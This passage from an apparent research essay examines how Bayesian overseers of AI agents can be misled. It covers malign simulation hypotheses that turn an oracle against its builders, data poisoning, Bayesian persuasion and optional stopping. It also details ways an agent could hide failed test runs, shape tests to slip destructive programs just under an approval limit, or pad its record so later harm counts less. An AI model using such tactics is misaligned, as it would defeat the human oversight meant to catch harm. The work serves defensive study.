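In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the universal prior is not the real cause of the problem. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world, and it wakes with no memories. It soon understands that world's laws perfectly, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not one of the wizards or anything else in the world. So it studies which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations simulate. It finds that many of them would simulate exactly its own point of view, and it starts to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

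Kosoy calls such a reasoner *Cartesian*. Its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and the world they describe does not include the reasoner. Each hypothesis therefore needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies how the physical world produces that stream. The honest hypothesis needs a long bridge rule, because the rule has to single out one sensor in a vast universe. The malign hypothesis can use a shorter one, because the simulators write the stream somewhere easy to find.

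On this diagnosis, the attack needs three things: a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough intelligence to reason about what other universes contain. Any powerful reasoner needs to prefer simple explanations, and Kosoy thinks it would be dangerous to rely on an AI that lacks the intelligence to reason about other universes. She concludes that a robust defense probably has to remove the Cartesian hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she wrote with Alexander Appel, proposes a way to do this. It describes agents whose hypotheses cover which computations the physical universe is running, so that an agent can locate itself in the world without a separate bridge rule.

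One reader objected that people don't reason like the being in the story, since no argument about other universes would persuade most people to stab a relative. The reader suggested that an AI could have a similar safeguard that stops it from acting when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that people do act against their instincts when they believe in heaven and hell, and that a safeguard triggered by every slight conflict would constantly stop the AI, while one that tolerated any conflict would let the malign hypotheses through because they are so much more probable.

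The cautious-maximum rule has the same problem. If the malign hypothesis leads by 20 bits, the rule keeps the honest one only if α is below about one in a million. If it leads by 100 bits, α must be below about 10⁻³⁰. With α that low, the rule also keeps any other malign hypothesis of similar weight to the honest one, including those that predict disaster from whatever the overseer is about to approve.

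### The argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without referring to program lengths. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built an Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and people ask the Oracle whether their president will approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in.

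War would go well by any ordinary calculation. But the Oracle notices that its question is very important, and that other civilizations could simulate an Oracle at such a moment with little computation. There might be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one, so it is probably simulated. The simulators' likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way. The Oracle estimates what the simulators want and finds that the aliens' values are more typical of civilizations in general than human values are. It concludes that the simulators will show it an approving president if it recommends giving in, and a disappointed one if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that giving in will bring approval, and the humans lose their territory.

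This Oracle can be misled without anyone tampering with it or lying to it. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators value and then serves them. An overseer that reasoned like the Oracle might approve such an AI.

The story replaces guesses about program lengths with guesses about how many simulations exist and why anyone runs them, which are no easier to check. But the story does show that a different simplicity prior wouldn't be enough to remove the problem if the overseer is intelligent enough to think of the argument and gives the simulators' motives enough weight.

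### Changing the prior

A *speed prior* adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a program's running time. This would reduce the weight of inhabited universes, because life has to evolve, discover physics and simulate other worlds before the program predicts anything useful. Xu thinks this might help but notes Evan Hubinger's argument that even fast programs could be malign, since a fast program can find and run another program that is less optimized for speed. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also doubts that a speed prior would be enough.

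A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed strictly limiting both the length and the running time of programs in the prior. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total error is still bounded relative to any efficient predictor within the limits. Another commenter answered that the time limit would exclude our universe, which takes far too much computation to simulate. The predictor would then depend on whatever efficient programs it found, and one of these might be a good predictor with goals of its own. Even with the error bound, such a program could predict accurately until a wrong prediction would serve its goals.

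Xu also considers choosing the version of the prior at random, for example by deriving the programming language from very precise historical data. Manipulators who couldn't predict the language couldn't concentrate on overseers that favor them. In the table above, this would remove about 20 of the 30 bits that the malign hypothesis saves in choosing a data stream, and the two hypotheses would have equal weight. The defense fails if some universes can simulate our history with little computation, or if manipulators in different universes can coordinate to cover different languages.

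### Mistaken beliefs and unusable ones

An overseer that is almost certain it is in a simulation might be wrong, or it might be right and still be useless to the people who built it.

Wyeth used to think that there was no attack. His argument was that if the best available method of reasoning takes the possibility of simulators seriously, we should too, and that letting them influence our beliefs is just responding to evidence. He changed his mind after conversations with several researchers, including Sam Eisenstat. A universal prior has no built-in expectation that somebody is running it on a computer. We know that anything that reasons about our universe is also part of it, so we aren't surprised to find a predictor attached to a sensor and a decision. An ideal overseer would be surprised, and would give extra weight to any hypothesis that explained the coincidence.

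Wyeth compares this to telling someone that they were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so a thinking being who cares about them must have made the world. To the extent that the overseer believes the malign hypothesis because of this surprise, it is making a mistake. Matolcsi's version doesn't obviously depend on the same mistake. He thinks he is probably in a simulation himself, at least while writing about simulations.

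Whoever is right, people couldn't use the overseer's verdicts. In Matolcsi's story, the aliens have enslaved a farmer's family. The farmer protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The farmer and the Oracle have different evidence about whether they are simulated, so a belief that is reasonable for one may be unreasonable for the other.

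Matolcsi thinks the problem comes mostly from asking for probabilities. A decision about war matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute and ends soon afterwards, so he would weight each possibility by what is at stake. He says he makes decisions almost entirely as if he were in the real world, even though he thinks he probably isn't.

An ideal overseer with a 5% limit on the probability of harm doesn't weight anything by its stakes. Its developers could instead ask it how likely harm is *if* the hospital is real. In the earlier example, the answer would be 60%, and the overseer would refuse. To give that answer, it would have to recognize which of its hypotheses describe simulations. If the malign hypotheses led by 100 bits, the probability that the hospital is real would be effectively zero, and the guardrail that Bengio's group proposed in 2025 would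 reject the question.

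## Can an adversary steer the overseer by choosing what it sees?

Even if no hypothesis in its prior is malign, an overseer needs somebody to deliver its evidence, and that somebody may want a particular verdict. In the hospital example, an agent could run a destructive program ten times and forward only the two clean runs. What the overseer should conclude from those two records depends on how it thinks they reached it:

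| What the overseer assumes | Probability that the program is destructive |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the program twice and reported both runs | 0.05% |
| The agent kept running it until it had two clean runs to report | 1% |
| The agent ran it ten times and reported only the clean runs | 99.99% |

The prior is 1% in every row, and the overseer applies Bayes' rule correctly each time. Under the second assumption, any program would eventually produce two clean runs, so they provide no evidence. Under the third, the eight missing runs must have been suspicious, which would almost never happen with an ordinary program. The overseer's likelihood therefore has to model how runs are reported as well as how the program behaves.

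An overseer that always takes its data at face value is much easier to mislead than one that models how someone selected the data.

### Records at face value

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, call a Bayesian "oblivious" if neither its prior nor its likelihood allows for an adversary. They studied how far an attacker could move its posterior by deleting some true records and duplicating others, without adding false ones. A deleted record drops out of the likelihood, and a duplicated one counts more than once. The attacker can make only a limited number of changes in total and a limited number of copies of any one record.

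This attacker knows the whole dataset and the form of the statistical model. It chooses a target posterior, then looks for the changes to the data that bring the victim's posterior closest to that target.

A trial in Mexico randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to receive access to microcredit (small business loans) or not. With all the data, the estimated average effect on profit was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% posterior probability, just included zero, which gives a government no reason to expand the program. After 20 changes, affecting 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so the loans now appeared to raise profits. The adversary in the coin example had to fix a larger share of the data, 2% of the tosses.

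A large dataset gave little protection here. In a simulated example with 100 data points, the attack mostly deleted or duplicated points that strongly influenced the fitted line, and Carreau and colleagues infer that noisy data are easier to manipulate. The microcredit model assumes normally distributed noise, which lets a few extreme profits greatly affect the average. The attack also noticeably changed the estimated amount of noise, so an alert analyst might have spotted it.

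Other attacks left fewer traces. On 404 Boston house-price records, 30 changes cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimated effect of a house's age hardly moved. The attack deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap ones with few. When Carreau and colleagues repeated it against a different prior, the selected records were similar. They conclude that with ample data, an attacker may not need to know the true prior.

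### Seven missing homes

An attacker usually wants to change a decision rather than the whole posterior, so *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) models an attacker who targets the decision directly. This attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the loss that the decision-maker assigns to each outcome.

In their example, a regulator must decide whether to require work to reduce radon, a radioactive gas, in a new home in Lake County, Minnesota. The work costs 2,000. Using a survey of 919 homes across the state, the regulator puts the expected health cost of doing nothing at 2,188, so it requires the work. A developer who wants to avoid this can delete records, but only from other counties. Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data, lowers the estimate to 1,976, and the regulator drops the requirement.

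The attack can work from outside the county because the model assumes that counties resemble one another and uses data from each to estimate the others. Statisticians like such models because they make good use of scarce data. An overseer that learned about one AI agent from the records of similar agents would have the same weakness. The example favors the attacker, though, because Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County for its close decision.

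A larger effect took more deletions. In a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse, frequently flooded sites had more zinc. The estimated effect was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples, or 13%, reduced it to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted sites were spread along the river and were not just the most extreme ones. Deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most obvious support to the effect worked much less well, so a reviewer who looked only for missing outliers could overlook the more effective attack.

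An attacker can also target the overseer's confidence. In a simulated regression, Naveiro and colleagues increased the posterior variance of one coefficient more than tenfold while keeping its posterior mean close to the original. An agent could use this against an overseer that refuses when it is sure of harm but asks for more tests when it is unsure.

### The same calculation as an audit

Both papers point out that defenders can use these methods to test how fragile a conclusion is. Before approving an action, an overseer's developers could search for the smallest set of deletions that would reverse the verdict. If deleting seven of 919 records is enough, the developers should check whether anyone could have removed that many, or collect more data.

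The audit's search methods are approximate. If they find that deleting seven records reverses the verdict, the true minimum is seven or fewer. If they find no reversal, a better search still might. The audit also starts from the data that arrived, so it can show that a verdict is fragile but can't restore records that somebody has already deleted.

Removing duplicates would defend against copied records, but Carreau and colleagues note that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and that the attacker can instead only delete records, which is far harder to detect. Consecutive serial numbers would expose simple deletions, as long as the agent doesn't control the numbering. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem for the Scientist AI by assuming that nobody has curated its data adversarially.

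### What a prosecutor can still gain

An overseer that knows how the agent selects evidence is strongly protected against steering, because its posterior must equal its prior on average, as in the proof of Doob's theorem. This holds for any disclosure policy the agent uses, provided that the overseer also updates on silence. So if some messages make the overseer less worried, others must make it more worried.

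But an overseer approves when its probability of harm is below a limit, rather than acting on its average belief, so an agent can arrange the evidence around that limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to conduct and must report the result in full.

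With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 50%, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate is 60%.

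The judge understands all this and reasons correctly. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Yet the judge reaches the right verdict in only 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

For a prior *p* below a threshold *q*, the prosecutor can achieve a conviction rate of at most p/q. The same formula applies to an agent seeking approval, with "safe" in place of "guilty". Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a program is destructive at 7.5%, above its 5% limit. The agent proposes a test that all safe programs and 64% of destructive ones pass. The program passes about 97% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability that it is destructive to just under 5%, so the overseer approves it.

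The overseer's probabilities are accurate and it keeps to its limit, but this test lets through about two-thirds of the destructive programs, all of which a thorough test would have caught. The overseer could prevent this by choosing the tests itself. If it can't choose them, its developers should set the limit on the assumption that agents will often stay just below it.

### What the prosecutor has to know

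This result assumes commitment: the prosecutor can't alter or hide the investigation's findings once they are known. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to requiring researchers to register a medical trial's design before it begins. They also show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold findings, as long as any report is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation took place. The judge then knows that findings exist and can count silence against the prosecutor.

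Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a committed sender gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The 60% is therefore an upper limit when the judge understands how the prosecutor behaves. That limit doesn't apply to a judge who takes the evidence at face value, because a prosecutor who could quietly discard every unhelpful result might convince such a judge of almost anything.

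The prosecutor must also know the judge's prior, because the best investigation leaves no margin for error. If the prior were 25% instead of 30%, an incriminating result from the same investigation would raise the probability of guilt to only about 44%, and the judge would acquit everyone. A secret prior or limit would therefore make an overseer harder to exploit, but also harder for outsiders to check. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior.

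The rule about average beliefs is also limited because it uses the overseer's own probabilities to calculate the average. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, when two people start with different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior on average. In the hospital example, the overseer starts at 1% and expects to stay there on average after one test run. Someone who starts at 50% expects the same run to raise the overseer's probability to about 3.5%. An agent that knows its program is destructive expects a rise to 6%, so it has good reason to avoid the test.

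Inviting several agents to report, in the hope that each will reveal what the others hide, can backfire. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosing verifiable information reduces a sender's payoff, senders may reveal less because others are also reporting, and the receiver can end up worse off with more senders. They don't find this problem when the payoff is reduced for hiding or falsifying information instead. An overseer with several informants should therefore make honest reporting easy and penalize concealment.

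### Choosing when to stop

An agent that reports every test can still choose when to stop testing. It might add one run at a time and ask for a verdict as soon as the results look good. This practice, called *optional stopping*, can invalidate a conventional statistical test, because the test's error rate assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

An agent's reason for stopping makes no difference to a Bayesian overseer if it depends only on results the overseer has also seen. Given those results, the probability of stopping is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. This doesn't apply to the agent in the opening example that ran the program until it had two clean runs, because it hid the other runs.

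The agent's chance of misleading the overseer by choosing when to stop testing is also limited. Suppose the overseer gives a false hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, and the agent wants to raise that probability to 0.95. The odds in favor of the false hypothesis must rise from 1 to 19. If the data come from the true hypothesis, these odds never rise in expectation, so by Ville's inequality the chance that they ever reach 19 is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%, even if the agent can go on testing forever.

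The prosecutor faces the same limit. An innocent defendant is convicted only if the odds of guilt rise from 3/7 to 1. The chance of this is at most 3/7, and the prosecutor's best investigation reaches that maximum.

An agent may get many attempts. If it submits ten unrelated destructive programs, and each has a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of leading the overseer to assign a 95% probability that it is safe, the chance that at least one gets through is about 42%. The overseer could reduce this risk by treating each failed attempt as evidence about whoever wrote the programs.

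The bound also becomes weaker when the true hypothesis covers many possibilities. In the drug-pump example, the theory that the update shifts doses covers shifts of every size. The 1/19 limit then applies to an average over sizes, weighted by their prior probability, and an adversary can far exceed it by choosing a size with very low prior probability. With the 10-milligram prior, the update that shifts doses by 0.02 milligrams won approval about 79% of the time after 10,000 measurements. An adversary that also chose the timing could do better still, because the same update would win approval about 96% of the time after only 1,000 measurements.

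### Foregone conclusions

The limit can disappear if the overseer's probabilities aren't *countably additive*. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite numbered list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. Some theorists require this only for finite lists, a weaker condition called *finite additivity*. It allows a uniform distribution over the positive whole numbers, in which every number has probability zero but the whole set has probability one.

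Suppose an agent names a whole number. If it is harmless, it picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If it is dangerous, it picks uniformly from all the whole numbers. The overseer starts with even odds. If the agent says 7, which has probability 1/128 if the agent is harmless and zero if it is dangerous, the overseer becomes certain that the agent is harmless. The same happens with any other number, so the overseer knows in advance that it will end up certain the agent is harmless, even though it starts at 50%.

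Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld analyzed this kind of failure in 1996 under the name "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". They gave conditions under which it can't happen and showed how it can happen when probability is only finitely additive. The average posterior then need not equal the prior, and the protections against persuasion and optional stopping both depend on that equality. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyzes an example of the same problem and calls the result "seemingly paradoxical".

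This can matter in practice because statisticians often use *improper* priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range and don't add up to one. Such a prior can behave like a finitely additive one. In the pump example, widening the prior made "no shift" more probable for the same data. If the width grows without limit, the probability of a shift falls to zero whatever the testers measure. An analyst who wanted to express no opinion about the size of the shift could therefore guarantee approval.

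An overseer with a countable hypothesis class avoids the problem if its prior weights add up to one and each hypothesis uses countably additive probabilities. Developers can check both conditions before collecting any data.

### Putting the adversary in the model

The natural reply to the attacks on an oblivious Bayesian is that a good Bayesian would include the adversary among its hypotheses. Adversarial risk analysis, described in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), is a method for doing this. The defender assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, and to how the opponent makes decisions, then works out what the opponent would do in each case. This gives a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, which the defender uses to choose the best response.

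Unlike standard game theory, this approach doesn't assume that the two sides know each other's goals and beliefs. The defender can also be unsure how the opponent reasons. For instance, it might give a one-third chance each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who reasons a single step ahead, and one who doesn't think strategically.

Suppose an overseer starts with a 20% probability that a program is destructive, will accept at most 5%, and receives a report of two clean test runs. Some developers report their first two runs whatever the results, while others keep testing until they have two clean runs and report only those.

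| Share of developers who select their results | Probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | Approve |
| 10%, whether the program is safe or not | 3.9% | Approve |
| 90% if the program is destructive, 10% if it is safe | 21% | Refuse |

In the last row, clean runs are slightly more common from destructive programs than from safe ones, so they raise the probability of harm a little. If the share of selective developers among those with safe programs stays at 10%, the verdict changes when the share among those with destructive programs passes about 14%. The overseer therefore needs a good estimate of the second share. It can't get one from the reports, because every selective developer sends the same two clean runs, so it needs other evidence, such as surprise inspections.

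A class containing every computable theory would already include every computable way of selecting evidence, so the overseer wouldn't have to anticipate the adversary's method. The overseer's prior would still have to give each method a suitable weight.

The overseer must also make more judgments as the adversary becomes more sophisticated. To predict an agent that plans one step ahead, the overseer must assess what the agent wants, what it thinks each action would lead to and what it expects the overseer to do. If the agent forms that expectation by modeling the overseer's reasoning, the overseer must assess three more things, and each further level of modeling adds another three. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when no more information is available and using an uninformative distribution for the rest. They cite evidence that people rarely go beyond the second level outside highly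 structured games such as chess, but this shouldn't be assumed to hold for an AI agent.

Any real system also has limited computing power. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, notes that the number of possible decisions grows exponentially with the number of strategic objectives, and so does the adversary's problem, which the defender also has to solve. An ideal overseer wouldn't have this limit, but it couldn't determine what the adversary wants through computation alone.

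### A test of adversary models

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested this approach on a different type of attack, in which the adversary alters an input after training. Their system treats the input it receives as a possibly corrupted version of a clean one and assigns probabilities to the ways an attacker might have changed it. One task was to recognize handwritten digits. These are the results for five versions, on clean images and under a strong attack that could change each image by a limited amount:

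| Defense | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard training on attacked images | 87% | 14% |
| Training against a mixture of known attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training against attacks generated by a neural network | 96% | 60% |
| Inferring the clean image when the input arrives | 89% | 81% |

Modeling the attacker helped a great deal, and training against a mixture of attacks did not reduce accuracy on clean images. But that mixture included the type of attack used in the test. The version with a neural network as its opponent assumed no fixed attack strategy and did somewhat worse. The last version was the most accurate under attack, but it needs the whole training set for every prediction and must calculate the probability of each possible alteration. Arce and colleagues say that for many realistic attacks there is no formula for this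 probability.

Even the best defense misclassified about one image in five, and the attacks were ones that researchers had already described. The experiments also didn't cover deleted or duplicated training records. Naveiro and colleagues call extending such defenses to data poisoning a natural next step.

Until someone does that, it may be easier to limit the agent's choices than to predict them. An overseer could choose the tests, fix their number in advance and have an independent machine record every run. In the opening example, a trustworthy record of ten runs would make the agent's two clean reports strong evidence against it. The overseer wouldn't need a theory of the agent's motives, but it would have to trust the machine.

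## Does a more cautious way of updating help?

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so a small error repeated over thousands of observations can build up to near-certainty in a wrong theory. Several statisticians have proposed keeping the single prior and letting the data move it less. The simplest version is the *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)^η

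The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. With η at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the overseer never learns. With η at 1/2, two observations move the odds as far as one does under Bayes' rule.

Updating more cautiously can make an overseer more likely to approve a harmful program. In the hospital example, a power of 1/2 means that one suspicious test run raises the probability that the program is destructive from 1% to only 2.8%, instead of 7.5%, so the overseer approves it.

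### Why any power below one helps

Barron's example of striped densities showed that a posterior can settle on very bad theories even when the prior meets Schwartz's condition, which requires it to put some weight near the truth in KL divergence. In *On Bayesian consistency*, Walker and Hjort (2001) gave simple conditions under which tempered posteriors converge on the truth in the stricter Hellinger distance. Xing and Ranneby (2008) later extended the theorem in a paper also titled *On Bayesian consistency*.

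Barron's example shows why tempering works. The truth is uniform, and a striped density equals 2 on half of the interval and 0 on the other half. Each observation is equally likely to double the striped density's likelihood relative to the truth or reduce it to zero. The average multiplier is 1, so the expected evidence for the striped density never shrinks. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 changes the multipliers to √2 and 0, which average 0.71. After 100 observations, the expected evidence has fallen by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

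Every wrong theory loses weight exponentially, at a rate that depends on its distance from the truth. Under Schwartz's condition, theories near the truth lose weight more slowly than that. With i.i.d. data, this condition alone is therefore sufficient for consistency when the likelihood is raised to any power below 1, even 0.99.

Martin (2014) told a statistics seminar that raising the likelihood to any fractional power avoids all known non-trivial examples of inconsistency. This claim can't cover priors that violate Schwartz's condition. In the simplified version of Freedman's example, a power of 1/2 reduces the wrong distribution's loss after 100 observations from about 220 nats to 110. It doesn't change that distribution's head start, which is typically at least 350 nats, so the wrong distribution ends up further ahead.

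Tempering also raises the limit on the overseer's total error. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the overseer's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's by up to ln(1/w)/η, instead of ln(1/w) under standard Bayes. For a perfect hypothesis with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, setting η = 1/2 raises the limit from 69 nats to 139, which allows thirteen errors of 10 nats each instead of six.

### Learning the power from the data

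Grünwald and van Ommen designed SafeBayes to choose the power for problems like their regression example, in which standard Bayes wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere and favored hypotheses with too many variables. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List some candidate powers. In the main experiment these ran from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
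3. Draw one hypothesis at random from that posterior, predict the next observation with it alone, and record the expected log loss.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total loss.

The third step differs from normal Bayesian practice, which averages the hypotheses' predictions before calculating the loss. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to an outcome that then occurs. Their average prediction is 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats, but their separate losses average 1.20 nats. The two figures are equal when the hypotheses agree. In the regression problem, the average predicted well while the individual hypotheses were bad, and SafeBayes penalizes this disagreement. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose the power using the loss of the average prediction, it stayed close to 1 and the problem remained.

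SafeBayes did well on the regression problem. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. Raising the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. In the control, where the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete. Grünwald's convergence theorem assumes that no hypothesis fits an observation better than another by more than a fixed factor. It also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior.

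Whoever supplies the data has some influence over which power SafeBayes picks. An agent might pad its record with trivial tasks so that SafeBayes picks a low power, which would make later evidence of harm count for less. SafeBayes also does not clearly help in the coin example, where the coin was fair but the overseer allowed only chances of 1/4 or 3/4 for heads. Both hypotheses have the same expected loss on a fair coin, so a randomly drawn hypothesis does equally badly at every power, and the power SafeBayes picks depends on chance.

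### A hundred observations at most

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive the power from an assumption about how wrong the data might be. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly, of which the overseer sees a slightly corrupted version. The *coarsened posterior* is the result of learning only that the ideal data lie within some distance R of the observed data. Since nobody knows R, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If the distance is KL divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with the power

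η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where *n* is the number of observations. When *n* is far below α, this is almost standard Bayes. However large *n* becomes, the data never count for more than α observations.

In Miller and Dunson's coin example, the overseer compares "the coin is fair" with "the coin has some other bias". They set α to 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the frequency of heads by about two percentage points. If corruption makes a fair coin land heads 51% of the time, standard Bayes eventually rejects fairness, while the coarsened posterior still supports it. At 56% heads, both reject fairness given enough data. Miller and Dunson also prove that, in the limit of large samples, a change in the data distribution that is small in their chosen distance causes only a small change in the coarsened posterior. Standard Bayes lacks this stability. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the model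 itself.

If the overseer has only two hypotheses, 1/4 and 3/4, and α is 100, the power after 10,000 tosses is 1/101, or about 0.01. A typical lead of 100 for one side, which gave odds of 3¹⁰⁰ under standard Bayes, now gives odds of about 3 to 1. If an adversary fixes 200 tosses as heads, the average lead is 200, which still gives odds of about 9 to 1 in favor of 3/4.

If tails stands for harm and the overseer tolerates a 30% risk, it needs odds of at least 9 to 1 to approve. These are its chances of approving an agent that does harm about half the time:

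| Tosses the adversary fixes | Typical coarsened odds for 3/4 | Approval under standard Bayes | Approval with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 50% | 2% |
| 200 | 9 to 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 400 | 78 to 1 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Coarsening almost eliminates the accidental approvals, but an adversary only has to fix twice as many tosses to be as sure of success as before. In the long run, it wins approval if it controls more than a fraction 2/α of the tosses, so anyone who knows α can calculate how large a share is enough.

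Developers could make the overseer harder to mislead by lowering α, but they would need a reason to choose a lower value. Miller and Dunson's rule for a fair coin sets α at 1/(2ε²), where ε is the expected shift in the frequency of heads. The adversary with 200 tosses shifts it by one percentage point, so the rule gives an α of 5,000. The power would then be 1/3 and the odds about 3⁶⁷ to 1, which is hardly any protection. The rule is meant to stop the overseer from rejecting a hypothesis that is nearly right, but here both hypotheses are badly wrong.

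A low α also weakens the best defense in this example, which was to add the fair coin to the hypothesis class, even with a tiny prior weight. With α at 100, balanced data raises the fair coin's odds against either wrong hypothesis by a factor of less than two million, however many tosses there are. If the fair coin's prior weight is one in a billion, it always remains less probable than either wrong hypothesis.

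Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is excessive uncertainty. In a simulated regression with 10,000 data points and a slightly wrong model, the standard 95% intervals were far from the true values of three of the six coefficients. The coarsened intervals contained all six true values, but some were much wider than necessary. For this test, they chose α using their knowledge of the truth, which an overseer's developers wouldn't have.

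### Scoring only what matters

Raising likelihoods to a power never changes which hypothesis fits best. In the earlier case where theory A was right about harm and theory B was closer to the truth overall, B led by about 120 nats after 1,000 actions. With α at 100, B still leads by about 11 nats, or more than 50,000 to 1.

To change the order, the overseer has to judge its hypotheses by something other than their fit to all the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with any loss function that suits the question:

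new probability of h ∝ P(h) × exp(−loss of h on the data)

Statisticians call this *generalized Bayes*. With log loss, the formula is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues derive the general formula by finding the distribution that minimizes expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They require the result to be the same whether the data arrive all at once or one observation at a time, and prove that the penalty must then be KL divergence.

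An overseer could use a loss that scores each theory only on its forecasts of harm. Over the same 1,000 actions, theory A would then lead by about 144 nats, and the agent could no longer discredit it by changing the pace of its harmless work. But this loss also discards useful evidence. In the hospital example, the overseer would have ignored the warning sign, which was a program opening files outside its own folder before it had harmed anyone.

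The scale of the loss matters as well as its form. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that a loss function can have any scale, whereas probabilities must add up to 1. Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling η, so someone has to decide how much weight the data should get relative to the prior.

### When the outliers are the harm

Another use of generalized Bayes is to limit the pull of any single observation. Suppose testers measure doses from the drug pump with a typical error of 1 milligram. Under squared-error loss, a measurement that is 100 milligrams off pulls the estimate 100 times as hard as one that is 1 milligram off. The *Huber loss* avoids this. For an error *r* and a cutoff *c*, it is

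r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 otherwise

An observation's pull stays constant beyond the cutoff. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) studies generalized posteriors built from losses like this one. It defines a *posterior breakdown point*, the share of the data that someone must replace to push the posterior arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is one half for convex losses with bounded pull and an uninformative prior. With some priors and losses, even replacing every record can't move the posterior arbitrarily far, which Marusic and colleagues consider undesirable.

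A high breakdown point rules out only arbitrarily large errors, but an adversary may only need to push an estimate slightly past a limit. A Huber loss should make the microcredit attack harder, because that attack relied partly on a few extreme profits. But limiting each observation's influence doesn't help in the coin example, because a single toss never changes the odds by more than a factor of three anyway, and the adversary's 200 heads look like any other heads.

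The newest of these methods, Hölder–Bayes (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026, *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*), also estimates how much of the data is contaminated. It takes the probability density each hypothesis assigns to each observation, raises it to a fixed power, and averages the results over the data. It then compares this average with the one expected if the hypothesis had produced all the data. Observations with a density close to zero add almost nothing to the average, so if they make up 20% of the data, the average falls about 20% short. This shortfall gives an estimate of the contaminated share without anyone having to specify in advance what contamination looks like.

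Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder–Bayes on a simulated regression with 1,000 data points, shifting some outcomes by six times the normal noise. With 40% of the points contaminated, standard Bayes had an average prediction error of 2.60 on clean test data, and a model designed to tolerate outliers had an error of 2.32. The error for Hölder–Bayes stayed close to 1, the level of the noise, and its estimate of the contaminated share was 39.9%. With no contamination, its estimate was still 3.5%.

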